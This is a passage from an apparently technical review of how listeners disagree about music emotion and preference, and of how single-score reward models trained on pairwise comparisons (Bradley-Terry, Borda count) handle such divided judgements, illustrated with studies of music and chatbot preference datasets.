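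Language explained little of the disagreement here too. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the 11 emotions, was 0.27 for all participants together and ranged from 0.25 for Mandarin to 0.34 for German within the four language groups. If most disagreement were between languages, alpha would have been much higher than 0.27 in every group. People who understood the lyrics agreed more about some emotions and less about others. Alpha for joy was 0.43 among those who understood the words and 0.33 among those who didn't, but for anger it was 0.27 and 0.36. Perhaps people who can't follow the words all rely on the loud guitars, while people who understand them also respond to what the singer is angry about.

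The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the emotion labels from the sound. They used labels from all participants or from one of 12 subgroups, such as people who liked the fragment or had more musical training. Only the labels from people who understood the lyrics consistently improved the results. These labels raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, by 0.056. For the other 11 subgroups, the change was between −0.141 and 0.026.

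This conflicts with a 2007 study by Yang and colleagues, who grouped listeners by traits such as sex, age and musical experience and found that group models were no better than a general one. But the two studies used different kinds of group. A listener's age and sex are the same for every song, but a Spanish speaker may understand the lyrics of one song and not the next. Understanding the lyrics is also closer to being a cause of disagreement, because the words can change what a listener thinks the song expresses.

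The improvement is weak evidence. The best of 12 subgroups may do well by chance, and the researchers had only 22 fragments, which they cut into 528 overlapping five-second segments. If segments of the same fragment were in both the training and test data, the classifier could score well by recognising the fragment. The researchers also seem to have scored each classifier against its own group's labels. A higher score could then mean only that those labels were easier to predict from the sound, not that the classifier would work better for these listeners than a general one. Testing both classifiers on new ratings from people who understood the lyrics would show whether it does.

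### Asking a new listener about divisive songs

Yang and colleagues found that models trained on one person's ratings did much better than a general model. But a new listener hasn't rated anything yet and may not want to label hundreds of songs. Gómez-Cañón, Cano and colleagues (2021), in *Let's agree to disagree*, suggest asking her about songs that earlier listeners disagreed about. If everyone has called a song cheerful, she will probably do the same, so her answer adds little. Her answer about a contested song is more informative because it shows which earlier listeners she resembles.

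Their method, consensus entropy, sorts ratings into the four quadrants of the valence-arousal plane, which roughly correspond to happy, tense, sad and calm. If $f_q$ is the share of annotators who placed a song in quadrant $q$, the song's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_q f_q \ln f_q.$$

Suppose six annotators split 1, 2, 3 and 0 over the quadrants. The entropy is

$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{6}\ln\tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{3}{6}\ln\tfrac{3}{6}\right) \approx 0.30 + 0.37 + 0.35 \approx 1.01,$$

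and the empty quadrant adds nothing. The maximum, for an even split over all four quadrants, is 1.39. The system asks the new listener about the ten songs with the highest entropy, retrains the model with her answers, and moves on to the next ten.

Choosing songs by entropy favours scattered votes over clean splits. If three annotators call the waltz happy and three call it tense, its entropy is only 0.69, so the system would ask about the 1, 2, 3, 0 song first. But asking about the waltz may reveal more about a listener, because scattered votes can also come from careless annotators or from a song that people hear differently each time. The method works best if the listener's answer reflects a lasting way of hearing music, and votes from a single session can't show whether it does.

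Gómez-Cañón and colleagues trained four types of classifier on DEAM, then adapted them to 46 listeners from AMG1608 who had each rated more than 150 songs. They set aside 15% of each listener's songs for testing and trained the classifiers on up to 100 of the rest. They tried choosing these training songs by disagreement in human votes, by disagreement among several classifiers, by both combined, and at random.

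Choosing songs by human disagreement was significantly better than random choice for only one of the four types of model, a convolutional neural network that learns from a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The advantage was about two percentage points of F1, with an average score of 0.48. Even this result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers trained five networks per listener and treated them as 230 separate results in the significance test, although they came from only 46 people.

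The network improved quickly at first and levelled off after 20 to 30 labels, so having some personal labels seems to matter more than which songs they cover. However, the networks had learned from DEAM, so part of the early improvement may have come from adjusting to the songs and raters in AMG1608, which any listener's labels might have helped them do. Retraining each network on another listener's labels for the same songs would show how much of the gain was personal.

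### Individual annotators in speech

Some speech datasets have far more labels per person. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) trained models of three individual raters on 5,954 to 7,845 labelled clips each, more than most music listeners will ever provide.

*The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Tavernor, El-Tawil and Mower Provost, 2024) uses much less data per person. It gives one speech model a separate output for each of 1,434 crowd workers, who labelled about 29 clips each on average. The outputs share most of the network, so every worker's labels help the model learn about emotional speech in general. In each training step, the model makes predictions only for workers who labelled the current clips, which reduces computation.

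On new clips, the concordance between the model's predictions for individual workers and their actual ratings was 0.63 for arousal and 0.39 for valence. These figures don't show that the model learned anything specific to each worker, since a model that predicted the same average for everyone would also agree with each worker to some extent. The researchers didn't report how well such a model would do.

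They also combined the individual predictions to reconstruct the whole spread of ratings. This was slightly more accurate than training a model on the spread directly, with an average distance from the actual spread of 0.503 compared with 0.515. The advantage was larger (0.507 compared with 0.601) on a podcast dataset rated mostly by other annotators, where all 1,434 outputs served as a simulated crowd. The simulated crowd was worse at predicting average valence, though, perhaps because many of the outputs had never learned to predict valence well. Modelling individual listeners can therefore help predict the spread of ratings, at least for speech.

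A new annotator still has no output of her own. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) matches her with an annotator who perceives emotion similarly, chosen from a dataset with over 10,000 annotators. In *Meta-PerSER*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2025) use meta-learning, which trains a model on many small adaptation tasks so that it can later adjust to a new person from a few examples. Their method did significantly better than their baselines on IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations. But according to Tavernor and colleagues, only six annotators labelled IEMOCAP, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work across a varied public.

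### Simulating a listener from a profile

A person's writing could substitute for some of the missing ratings. *MusicTwins* (Liessens Dujardin and Miao, 2026) trains a language model that processes audio to answer questions about music as a particular person would. The model receives a summary of the person's background, views, personality and musical history, and can look up things the person has written. The profiles are built from Reddit posts, and the paper lists reward models as a possible use.

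The researchers tested the model on 600 questions about ten people who weren't in the training data. Its score for matching these people's responses to music rose from 45.5 to 56.7 out of 100. On questions drawn from writings withheld from the model, it rose from 31.5 to 40.7. The untrained model had the same profiles and posts, so the gain came from learning to use them better. To show that a profile makes the answers personal, the researchers would also need to give the model somebody else's profile and check that it did worse. They used random profiles only in a test of general knowledge about music.

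Liessens Dujardin and Miao mention other limits. The recordings were mostly classical, Reddit posts are only a proxy for how someone would respond, and the system treats a person as stable although taste and emotion change. Another language model did most of the scoring, so some of the gain might come from answers that sound like the person but don't match how she hears the music.

### The costs of modelling people

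Personal models need labels from their own users, and many more of them if the ratings have to follow a song over time. *Personalized Dynamic Music Emotion Recognition with Dual-Scale Attention-Based Meta-Learning* (2024) calculates that rating twenty 30-second clips every half second takes 1,200 labels. Personalised reward models would face a similar shortage of labels if each user made only a few comparisons.

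With few ratings, a model should stay close to the average and move towards the listener as evidence builds up. Suppose Anna's first $n$ ratings are on average 2 points below those of other listeners. If lasting differences between people have variance $V_p$ and passing errors have variance $V_e$, both roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate of her lasting difference is

$$-2 \times \frac{V_p}{V_p + V_e/n}.$$

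If the two variances are equal, the estimate is −1 after one rating and −1.8 after nine. The estimate only corrects for Anna's overall tendency to rate low. Learning that she hears minor keys as gloomy would require her ratings of enough songs in both major and minor keys.

Until those ratings arrive, the system could start from the average of Anna's group instead of everyone's, but treating that average as her own view would be stereotyping. If a service stopped recommending the waltz throughout the country where 40% find it cheerful, those listeners would miss a song they might like and have no chance to correct the mistake. The evidence from GlobalMood suggests that using nationality would improve accuracy very little. A group guess is easier to defend if the listener can overrule it and her own ratings soon replace it.

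Her own ratings, however, may reveal things she didn't mean to disclose. Gómez-Cañón, Lennie and colleagues (2022), in *Polarization through Colombian not-so-popular music and algorithms*, examined this during Colombia's 2022 presidential election. They played songs associated with the left-wing FARC guerrillas and the right-wing AUC paramilitaries to 49 Colombians, trained a model of each person's felt emotions, and checked whether its predictions revealed that person's politics.

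The results were mixed. For left-leaning participants whose models used only the lyrics, AUC songs made up 65% of the ten songs most likely to provoke negative feelings, and FARC songs made up 35%. But for right-leaning participants with the same type of model, AUC songs again outnumbered FARC songs, by 45% to 22.5%. Only models that used both sound and lyrics consistently matched the politics of both groups. The study had just 12 right-leaning participants, divided among four types of model, so a few unusual people could have produced either pattern. The researchers conclude that they have no strong evidence that the models captured political views.

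Gómez-Cañón and colleagues worry that "emotion regulation" could become "emotion manipulation". A model that predicts which songs make someone angry could help her avoid them, but a campaign could use the same predictions to provoke her. A recommender could also keep her away from music associated with opposing political views. The experiment used openly political songs, which should make political views unusually easy to detect, so an ordinary playlist would probably reveal less per song. But a streaming service may have thousands of a person's listening choices instead of 30 ratings.

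They urge music researchers to ask what such systems are for before building them. A film library that wants to know how many viewers will find a track bleak can use the share of listeners who gave each rating, without identifying them. A service that picks songs for Anna has a better reason to store her answers, but it doesn't need to know her politics or nationality.

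## What a single-score reward model learns from divided comparisons

A standard reward model gives each song one score for all listeners. If ten people split six to four over two songs, training still has to rank one song above the other. Which song ranks higher can depend on how the developer prepared the votes, and even on which other songs people compared.

### Why researchers collect comparisons

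*MusAV*, by Bogdanov, Lizarraga-Seijas and colleagues, presents a dataset for testing models of arousal and valence. It contains 2,092 excerpts, each 30 seconds long, from 1,404 genres. Three of the 20 annotators listened to each pair of excerpts and judged which had more arousal and which had more valence. They could also answer "same".

The researchers chose comparisons partly because people find them easier than rating a song on a scale. Earlier studies had also found that people agree more with each other, and with their own earlier answers, when they compare songs. Comparisons are useful for testing too, because a researcher can check which excerpt each model ranks higher even if the models give their predictions on different scales.

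Comparisons cancel out a listener's habit of rating everything high or using only part of the scale. Anna may keep all her ratings between 4 and 6 while Ben uses everything from 1 to 9, but if they put the songs in the same order, they will answer every comparison alike. These habits can still have some effect when listeners can answer "same", because one person may ignore a small difference that another counts. For 23% of pairs on arousal and 26% on valence, two annotators agreed and the third differed only over whether the excerpts were the same.

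People who compare excerpts instead of rating them can still disagree because they are careless, misread the question or hear the music differently. In MusAV, annotators split on 31% of pairs for arousal and 36% for valence, with at least one choosing each excerpt. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.48 for arousal and 0.39 for valence, even though the annotators all had a background in music and technology and the researchers had equalised the loudness of the excerpts. Nobody rated the same excerpts on a scale, so we can't tell from MusAV how much disagreement the comparisons removed.

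Bogdanov and colleagues tested models only on pairs without opposite answers. That is reasonable for checking whether a model gets clear cases right, but a perfect score doesn't show how the model handles the third of pairs with opposite answers.

### Ten listeners and three songs

Comparisons also discard how much a listener prefers one song to another. Suppose ten people score how much they like three songs on a scale from 1 to 9, and when comparing two songs, always pick the one they scored higher.

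| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six listeners' score | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Four listeners' score | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Mean score | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Votes won over all pairs | 12 | 14 | 4 |

A beats B by six votes to four and beats C by the same margin. All ten listeners prefer B to C.

A Bradley-Terry model predicts the chance that one option beats another from only the difference between their scores. Trained on A and B alone, it ranks A first, with a best-fitting gap of ln(6/4), or 0.41. Trained on all three pairs, it ranks B first, 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. It then predicts that 58% of listeners prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The order of A and B reverses because the developer added votes about C, although no listener changed her mind about A or B.

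In voting theory, A is called the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head-to-head. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the rule reward models implicitly follow can fail to select the Condorcet winner.

### The Borda count theorem

That rule is the Borda count, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes each wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training follows it whenever the data contain hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. A listener's identity, mood and reading of the instructions are all hidden context.

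Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of people who prefer song $a$ to song $b$, with a tie counting as half a vote for each. With $n$ songs, the Borda count is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where a song's comparison with itself counts as a half. The theorem is that the learned scores satisfy $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$.

The proof starts from the point where training can't improve the fit any further. There, nudging any one song's score up or down no longer lowers the average penalty. Setting the derivative of the penalty to zero gives, for every song $a$,

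$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for the song, and the right side is the number it actually gets, both counted in shares of the vote. For song B in the example, the model predicts 58% against A and 82% against C, while the true shares are 40% and 100%. Both sets of shares add up to 1.40. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every song, so a song with more wins must have a higher score.

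*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. All three assumed that people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. The later theorem drops that assumption, so it covers people who disagree in ways the model can't represent.

The theorem also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, every pair comes up equally often, the same population judges every pair, and the model can give any song any score. Halpern and colleagues relax the equal-frequency assumption, allowing some songs to come up more often than others as long as the developer draws the two songs in each pair independently from the same collection. A song's Borda count is then its chance of beating a song drawn at random from that collection.

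A real reward model can't set each song's score freely, because it calculates all the scores with the same network. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the weights that best fit all the comparisons together can give an option a higher score than one that everybody prefers to it. The Borda count would never do this, so a real model may differ from it in worse ways than passing over a majority favourite.

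### What happens to strength of feeling

The Borda count averages people's rankings, while the mean averages their scores. In the example, six listeners rank A one place above B, which gives A an advantage of six places. The other four rank B two places above A, which gives B an advantage of eight, so B wins by two places.

Those four listeners scored B six points higher than A, but the comparisons reflect this gap only by C's place between the two songs in their ranking. If the developer replaced C with a song that everybody liked least, these listeners would rank B only one place above A, and A would win by 16 votes to 14.

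Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same order as the mean when people's deviations from each option's mean are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, provided that distribution isn't too unusual. Momentary lapses of attention might come close to meeting these conditions, but lasting camps of listeners don't. The listeners who dislike A in the example are the same ones who love B, so their deviations aren't independent, and some songs divide people more than others, so the distributions differ.

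They also give a case in which the reward model favours an option that has neither the highest mean nor majority support. The first of three options is worth 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The second is worth 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and the third is worth 2 for everybody. The first option has the highest mean, at 6, and wins both its comparisons with 60% of the vote. But the second beats the third with 90% of the vote, which gives it a Borda count of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the first, so the reward model ranks it top. Halpern and colleagues note a classic criticism that Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. This suggests that a music generator trained in this way could drift towards songs that few people dislike.

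Replacing the Borda count with another rule wouldn't recover the mean. Suppose everyone gives one song a 5. In one audience, half the listeners give a second song 8 and half give it 4, for a mean of 6. In another, half give it 6 and half give it 2, for a mean of 4. Both audiences split evenly when they compare the songs, so no method that uses only their choices can determine which song has the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that comparisons can't always identify the option with the highest average value.

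This can hurt a minority that cares a great deal. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. They slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students badly need that information, but their votes count the same as everyone else's, so the reward model learns to give answers that mention the grant a low score. The researchers also say that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

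Real choices are less consistent than those in these examples. Someone who barely prefers one song will sometimes pick the other, so repeating the comparison many times would reveal how strong her preference is. But a developer who has only one answer from each person can't measure the strength of a preference this way. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much satisfaction people can lose because this information is missing. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that she picks A over B with probability $\sigma(k(u(A)-u(B)))$, where a larger $k$ means more consistent choices.

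With one comparison per person, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility is at least about $k/2$ times what the method achieves. At $k = 5$, a person with the strongest possible preference picks her favourite 99% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. For large $k$, the standard reward model's worst-case factor is at least about twice this minimum. If the generator must also stay close to its earlier behaviour, the worst-case factor grows exponentially with $k$. It has no limit if the developer doesn't draw the two options in a pair independently, for example when pairing songs of the same genre. These factors come from populations built to be as unfavourable as possible, so they don't estimate the loss for real listeners.

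Training on the liking scores themselves would avoid the problem, because a model trained with squared error learns the mean score. But it would also bring back the differences in how listeners use the scale, which comparisons remove. In the example, the four listeners' scores span six points and the other six listeners' scores span only three. The four may feel more strongly, or they may just use more of the scale. A developer could stretch everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, which leaves B ahead of A by 0.8 to 0.6, but this assumes that everyone likes their favourite equally. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

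### The effect of which songs people compare

Suppose a developer draws the songs for each comparison at random, but C comes up more or less often than the others. B then ranks above A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. By setting how often C appears, the developer in effect decides which of A and B ranks higher, even if they think of C as a filler song.

Comparisons for a music generator usually involve its own outputs, so they reflect what it tends to produce. If it produced four nearly identical versions of A for every B and C, and listeners split evenly between the versions, each version of A would win 27 votes and B would win 26. A would now rank first because the generator had produced more versions of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours. It requires a measure of how similar two outputs are, which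 is difficult in music because listeners often disagree about similarity too.

Developers can also change the winner before training starts. Many take a majority vote on each pair and discard how the votes were divided. A then has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A ranks first. Ranking by pairwise wins is another voting rule, called the Copeland rule. Whether A or B ranks first therefore depends on a step many developers would regard as routine data cleaning.

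People who understand the Borda count can exploit it. If the six listeners who prefer A claimed to like C more than B, the totals would be 12 votes for A, 10 for C and 8 for B, and A would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users who know that their choices influence a music service might have more.

### Divided judgements of chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two datasets of chatbot answers to study how often people disagree in real preference data and whether reward models detect the disagreement. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned the scores for about 12,000 pairs into preferences. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting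 pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and identified ten likely causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
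| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the system's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotation errors. The table makes this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the annotators. A person who chose the longer answer may not consistently prefer long answers. As with music ratings, only repeated judgements could show whether the preference lasts.

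The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. A model that had learned which pairs divide people would give those pairs smaller score gaps than pairs people agreed on. The researchers therefore used the gap to pick out strongly divided pairs, a task on which guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every annotator's label made no real difference (0.44 and 0.49). Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

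Training on every label lowered the MultiPref model's confidence. On pairs with high agreement, the average probability it gave to the answer it favoured fell from 79% to 67%. But it seems to have become less confident in general, without learning which pairs called for less confidence. Language models acting as judges had a similar problem, naming a winner for 74% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed.

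Some of the causes should also apply to music, though this is an inference. "Upbeat workout music" is unclear in the same way as many chatbot prompts, and aesthetic taste probably matters much more for songs than for explanations. Refusals and factual errors have no close equivalent in music. The percentages don't apply either, because they depend on the requests, the number of annotators and the definition of a divided pair.

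The reward models' failure seems to come more from how they are trained than from their use on text, so it could easily recur in music. A model can give the two outputs in a new pair similar scores only if something in them indicates that people will disagree. In the DEAM experiments, networks given the audio couldn't predict which songs had a wide spread of ratings. MusAV includes each annotator's answers, so a researcher could train a Bradley-Terry model on some of its pairs and check whether, in the remaining pairs, the score gaps are smaller where annotators disagreed.

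### When a small gap preserves the split

In principle, the Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to hide disagreement. If a developer trains it on every vote about a single pair, and a share $p$ of listeners prefer A, the best-fitting gap is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A six-to-four split gives a gap of 0.41, a nine-to-one split gives 2.20, and an even split gives 0. Anyone who knows the gap can work out the share, so one score per song can record how close the vote was.

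The generator may even reproduce the split. If it used to produce A and B equally often, the ideal ratio between them after training is $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where β again scales the penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. With β at 1, 60% of its songs are A, exactly matching the vote. A weaker penalty or best-of-ten sampling destroys the match:

| Listeners who prefer A | Score gap | Share of A, β = 1 | Share of A, β = 0.1 | Share of A, best of ten |
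|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The reward model is accurate in every row, but as Halpern and colleagues warn, strong optimisation can magnify small differences in reward.

The score gap can also be wrong from the start. A majority vote turns a six-to-four split into a unanimous one, and training then keeps widening the gap. Some developers remove contested pairs altogether. HelpSteer2's original release left out the examples with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their study. Even with every vote included, one set of scores can't always match the votes on every pair, which is why the three-song model predicted 58% for B where the vote was 40%.

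Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary* that developers usually collect one person's choice per pair. The model must then infer how people would split from single votes on similar pairs. To test how well models do this, the researchers asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs of text outputs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. On datasets the model hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.25, though these are based on 10 and 34 pairs.

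Padmakumar and colleagues then had a language model simulate ten votes per training pair and changed the training penalty to require a wider score gap where those votes agreed. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers from 0.57 to 0.63. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated votes may misrepresent how real people divide.

Even an accurate gap of zero is ambiguous. Listeners may split evenly because they can hardly tell two pieces of lobby music apart, or because half love one song and can't stand the other while the rest feel the opposite. A music service could play either song in the first case, whereas in the second it would displease half the audience whichever it played. MusAV's annotators could mark the first kind of pair as "same", but a Bradley-Terry model that counts each tie as half a vote for each song loses the distinction. Before testing their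 models, Bogdanov and colleagues dropped the pairs judged the same, which were about one in seven of the pairs on which annotators agreed.

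## Reward models for generated music

Several research groups have trained reward models on listeners' judgements of AI-generated songs. Most of these models give each song a single score for all listeners, so they rank songs roughly by Borda count. How much anyone can later learn about disagreement among the listeners depends on who judged the songs, how many people judged each pair, and which details the researchers kept.

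### A reward model from 300,000 choices

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) collected choices from people who were trying out MusicLM, a Google music generator, on a public website. A user typed a prompt, heard two 20-second clips and could give a trophy to one of them. The researchers gave no instructions because they wanted to capture users' overall taste. They kept 300,000 choices, all from users who had listened to both clips. Each prompt produced two new clips, so normally only one person judged each pair, and the data can't show what share of listeners would prefer each clip.

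The researchers then trained a Bradley-Terry reward model that received the prompt and the audio, but nothing about the user. On 15,000 choices held back from training, it picked the user's favourite 60% of the time.

They also built separate rewards for sound quality and for matching the prompt. Three raters scored each clip's sound quality from 1 to 5, and a model learned to predict the average. The reward for matching the prompt needed no new human judgements, because an existing model called MuLan calculated how similar the text and audio were. Neither quality explained much of what users chose. Users preferred the clip with the higher sound-quality score 53.3% of the time, and the clip that matched the prompt better 51.6% of the time.

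The researchers trained one version of MusicLM on the two specific rewards, another on the user reward, and a third on the specific rewards followed by the user reward. With ties excluded, raters preferred these versions to the original in 83%, 74% and 87% of comparisons, respectively. They also preferred the third version to the first in 66% of comparisons and to the second in 62%.

The researchers chose raters who had long experience of varied music and spoke fluent English, and three of them judged each of these comparisons. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge a "population gap" between these raters and the users. The 74% therefore shows that training on a reward learned from users' choices also improved the music for a different group of people. Cleaner sound may be part of the reason, since training on the user reward raised the predicted sound quality from 3.5 to 4.

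### What an accuracy of 60% means

Members of the research team judged 156 of the users' pairs themselves and chose the same clip as the user 60% of the time. The reward model's accuracy was also 60%, but this doesn't show that the model is as good as it could be. Suppose that in every pair, a share $p$ of listeners prefer the more popular song. Two random listeners then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

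while a model that always picks the more popular song matches a random listener with probability $p$. If every pair splits listeners 72 to 28, two listeners agree 60% of the time and the best possible model scores 72%. But if listeners are unanimous about a fifth of the pairs and evenly divided over the rest, two listeners still agree 60% of the time, and the best possible model scores only 60%. If the team's taste was typical of users, the reward model could be perfect or 12 points short of perfect. Several votes on each pair would show which.

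Accuracy is just as hard to interpret when people give scores. *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied recordings of karaoke singers in China. The researchers first asked 165 amateurs, five per recording, to rate how appealing the voices were from 1 to 5. Each amateur had to use all five scores about equally often, yet the vast majority of the averages fell between 2 and 4. If the amateurs had agreed perfectly, 60% of the averages would have been in that range, compared with about 92% if they had rated at random, so they probably agreed very little. The researchers decided that amateurs' tastes varied too much and used two professional vocal coaches instead.

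The coaches often disagreed too. Both scored the same 30 performances from 1 to 5, and their scores for emotional expression matched exactly 28.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 83% of the time. Chance could explain much of this agreement. If both coaches had scored at random, giving a 3 40% of the time, 2 and 4 20% each, and 1 and 5 10% each, they would have matched exactly 26% of the time and come within one point 66% of the time.

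A model trained on both coaches' scores came closer to coach A's scores than coach B did. As with GPT-4.5's estimates of social norms, predictions near the average will usually be closer to each rater than the raters are to each other, so this result doesn't mean that the model was a better judge of singing than coach B.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a single correct score is "a statistical fiction". Even so, they trained their main models on one coach's scores for 1,000 recordings, so accuracy on these data would only measure agreement with that coach. They instead used a ranking test, in which the model sorted performances into high, medium and low tiers. An evaluator then listened to one performance from each tier and judged whether the quality clearly decreased in that order. For emotional expression, the evaluator agreed with the model's order 76.7% of the time. Ranking avoids differences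 in how people use a scale, but an evaluator with different taste might still rank the performances differently.

### Separate scores for musicality and instructions

A single vote can't show whether a listener chose a song because it sounded better or because it followed the prompt more closely. For *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore had 31 annotators, whom they describe as experts, judge the two separately. For each pair of generated songs, the annotators chose the more musical song and the one that followed the instructions better, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5.

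The dataset contains 4,027 of these judgements, but only 492 pairs were judged by more than one annotator. On those pairs, two annotators agreed on musicality 72% of the time and on instruction following 69% of the time. The researchers collected no personal identifiers and only limited information about the annotators.

They also had Qwen3-Omni, an AI model that can process audio, label about 110,000 pairs. It judged each pair twice, with the song order swapped the second time, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which its two answers agreed. This reduces the effect of song order, but it probably also removes many close pairs, which are the most likely to divide listeners.

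The researchers trained a reward model first on these machine labels and then on human judgements. The second step lowered its agreement with Qwen3-Omni about musicality from 81% to 64% and raised its accuracy on 500 human-labelled test pairs from 71% to 78%. When annotators judged the test pairs again, they matched the original musicality labels only 75% of the time. By the earlier reasoning, the best possible accuracy could then be anywhere from 75% to about 85%, so the model can score 78% without being a better judge of music than the annotators.

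Annotators chose the same song for musicality and for following instructions in 82% of their judgements. The reward model's two scores had a correlation of 0.853, which Ma and colleagues see as a sign that it hasn't fully separated the two qualities. But if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.853 means that both scores are higher for the same song in about 83% of random pairs. The model may therefore separate the qualities about as much as the annotators did. A better test would be to check whether the model's two scores point to different songs in the same pairs where the annotators chose different songs.

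The annotators may have found the two hard to separate as well. They were told to judge musicality independently of the prompt, but a version of the reward model that received the prompt predicted their musicality choices better than one that didn't (75.6% compared with 70.2%). Ma and colleagues suggest that a request for "lo-fi" music might make poor sound quality seem like an artistic choice, or that the prompt might simply help the model notice flaws in the audio.

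The model also tends to give classical, jazz and pop songs higher musicality scores than electronic or experimental ones. This could reflect the annotators' taste, or the generators may be worse at electronic music. The difference matters less when a developer compares two songs made from the same prompt, since they will usually be in the same genre. It matters more if the developer uses a minimum score to choose songs for a training set, because that would remove more of the electronic music.

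### Calibration on pooled votes

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a reward model on four public datasets together.

| Dataset | Judges | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Crowd workers | 12,480 |
| SongEval | Professional musicians | 2,491 |
| MusicPrefs | Crowd workers | 2,012 |
| Music Arena | Users of a public website | 571 |

The labels in these datasets don't all mean the same thing. MusicPrefs workers judged songs without seeing the prompts, whereas Music Arena users judged them as answers to a prompt. SongEval contains ratings instead of choices, so the researchers paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point and counted the higher-rated song as the winner. TuneJury gives each song one score and receives no information about which dataset or listener a label came from. Ties count as half a vote for each song.

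On 2,035 test pairs without ties, TuneJury picked the winner 70.9% of the time. Its makers also report that it is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often its picks win. To check this, they sorted the test pairs into ten groups by score gap. In one group, the model gave its picks an average 70% chance of winning, and they won 71% of the time. Across the ten groups, the average difference between predicted and actual win rates was 3.4 percentage points.

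This kind of calibration reveals little about individual listeners. Suppose TuneJury predicts a winner in each of 100 pairs of songs, with a 70% probability each time, and 70 of its predictions are right. Listeners might be split 70 to 30 over every pair, with different people in the minority each time. They might instead all prefer the predicted song in 70 pairs and all prefer the other song in the other 30. Or the same 70% of listeners might prefer the predicted song in every pair, while the remaining 30% always prefer the alternative. If Ben belongs to that 30%, the model is wrong about him every time. One result per pair, with no record of who voted, can't distinguish these cases. Pairwise calibration is a different property, which requires the share of reward functions that score one song higher to match the share of people who prefer it.

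Pooling datasets can also hide calibration errors on individual ones. TuneJury was right about 91% of SongEval's test pairs and 67% of AIME's. Its overall calibration could look good even if it were overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on another.

The calibration didn't hold for newer music either. On Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after the training data ended, accuracy fell to 54%. When the score gap was above 1.2, the model predicted at least a 77% chance that the higher-scoring piece would win, but it won only 62% of the time. Four of the 11 generators in these comparisons were new to the model. Kim and colleagues used about 100 of the new votes to adjust the scores for each generator, which recovered about five percentage points of accuracy. These adjustments didn't improve accuracy on April's votes, where the unadjusted model was already right 64% of the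 time.

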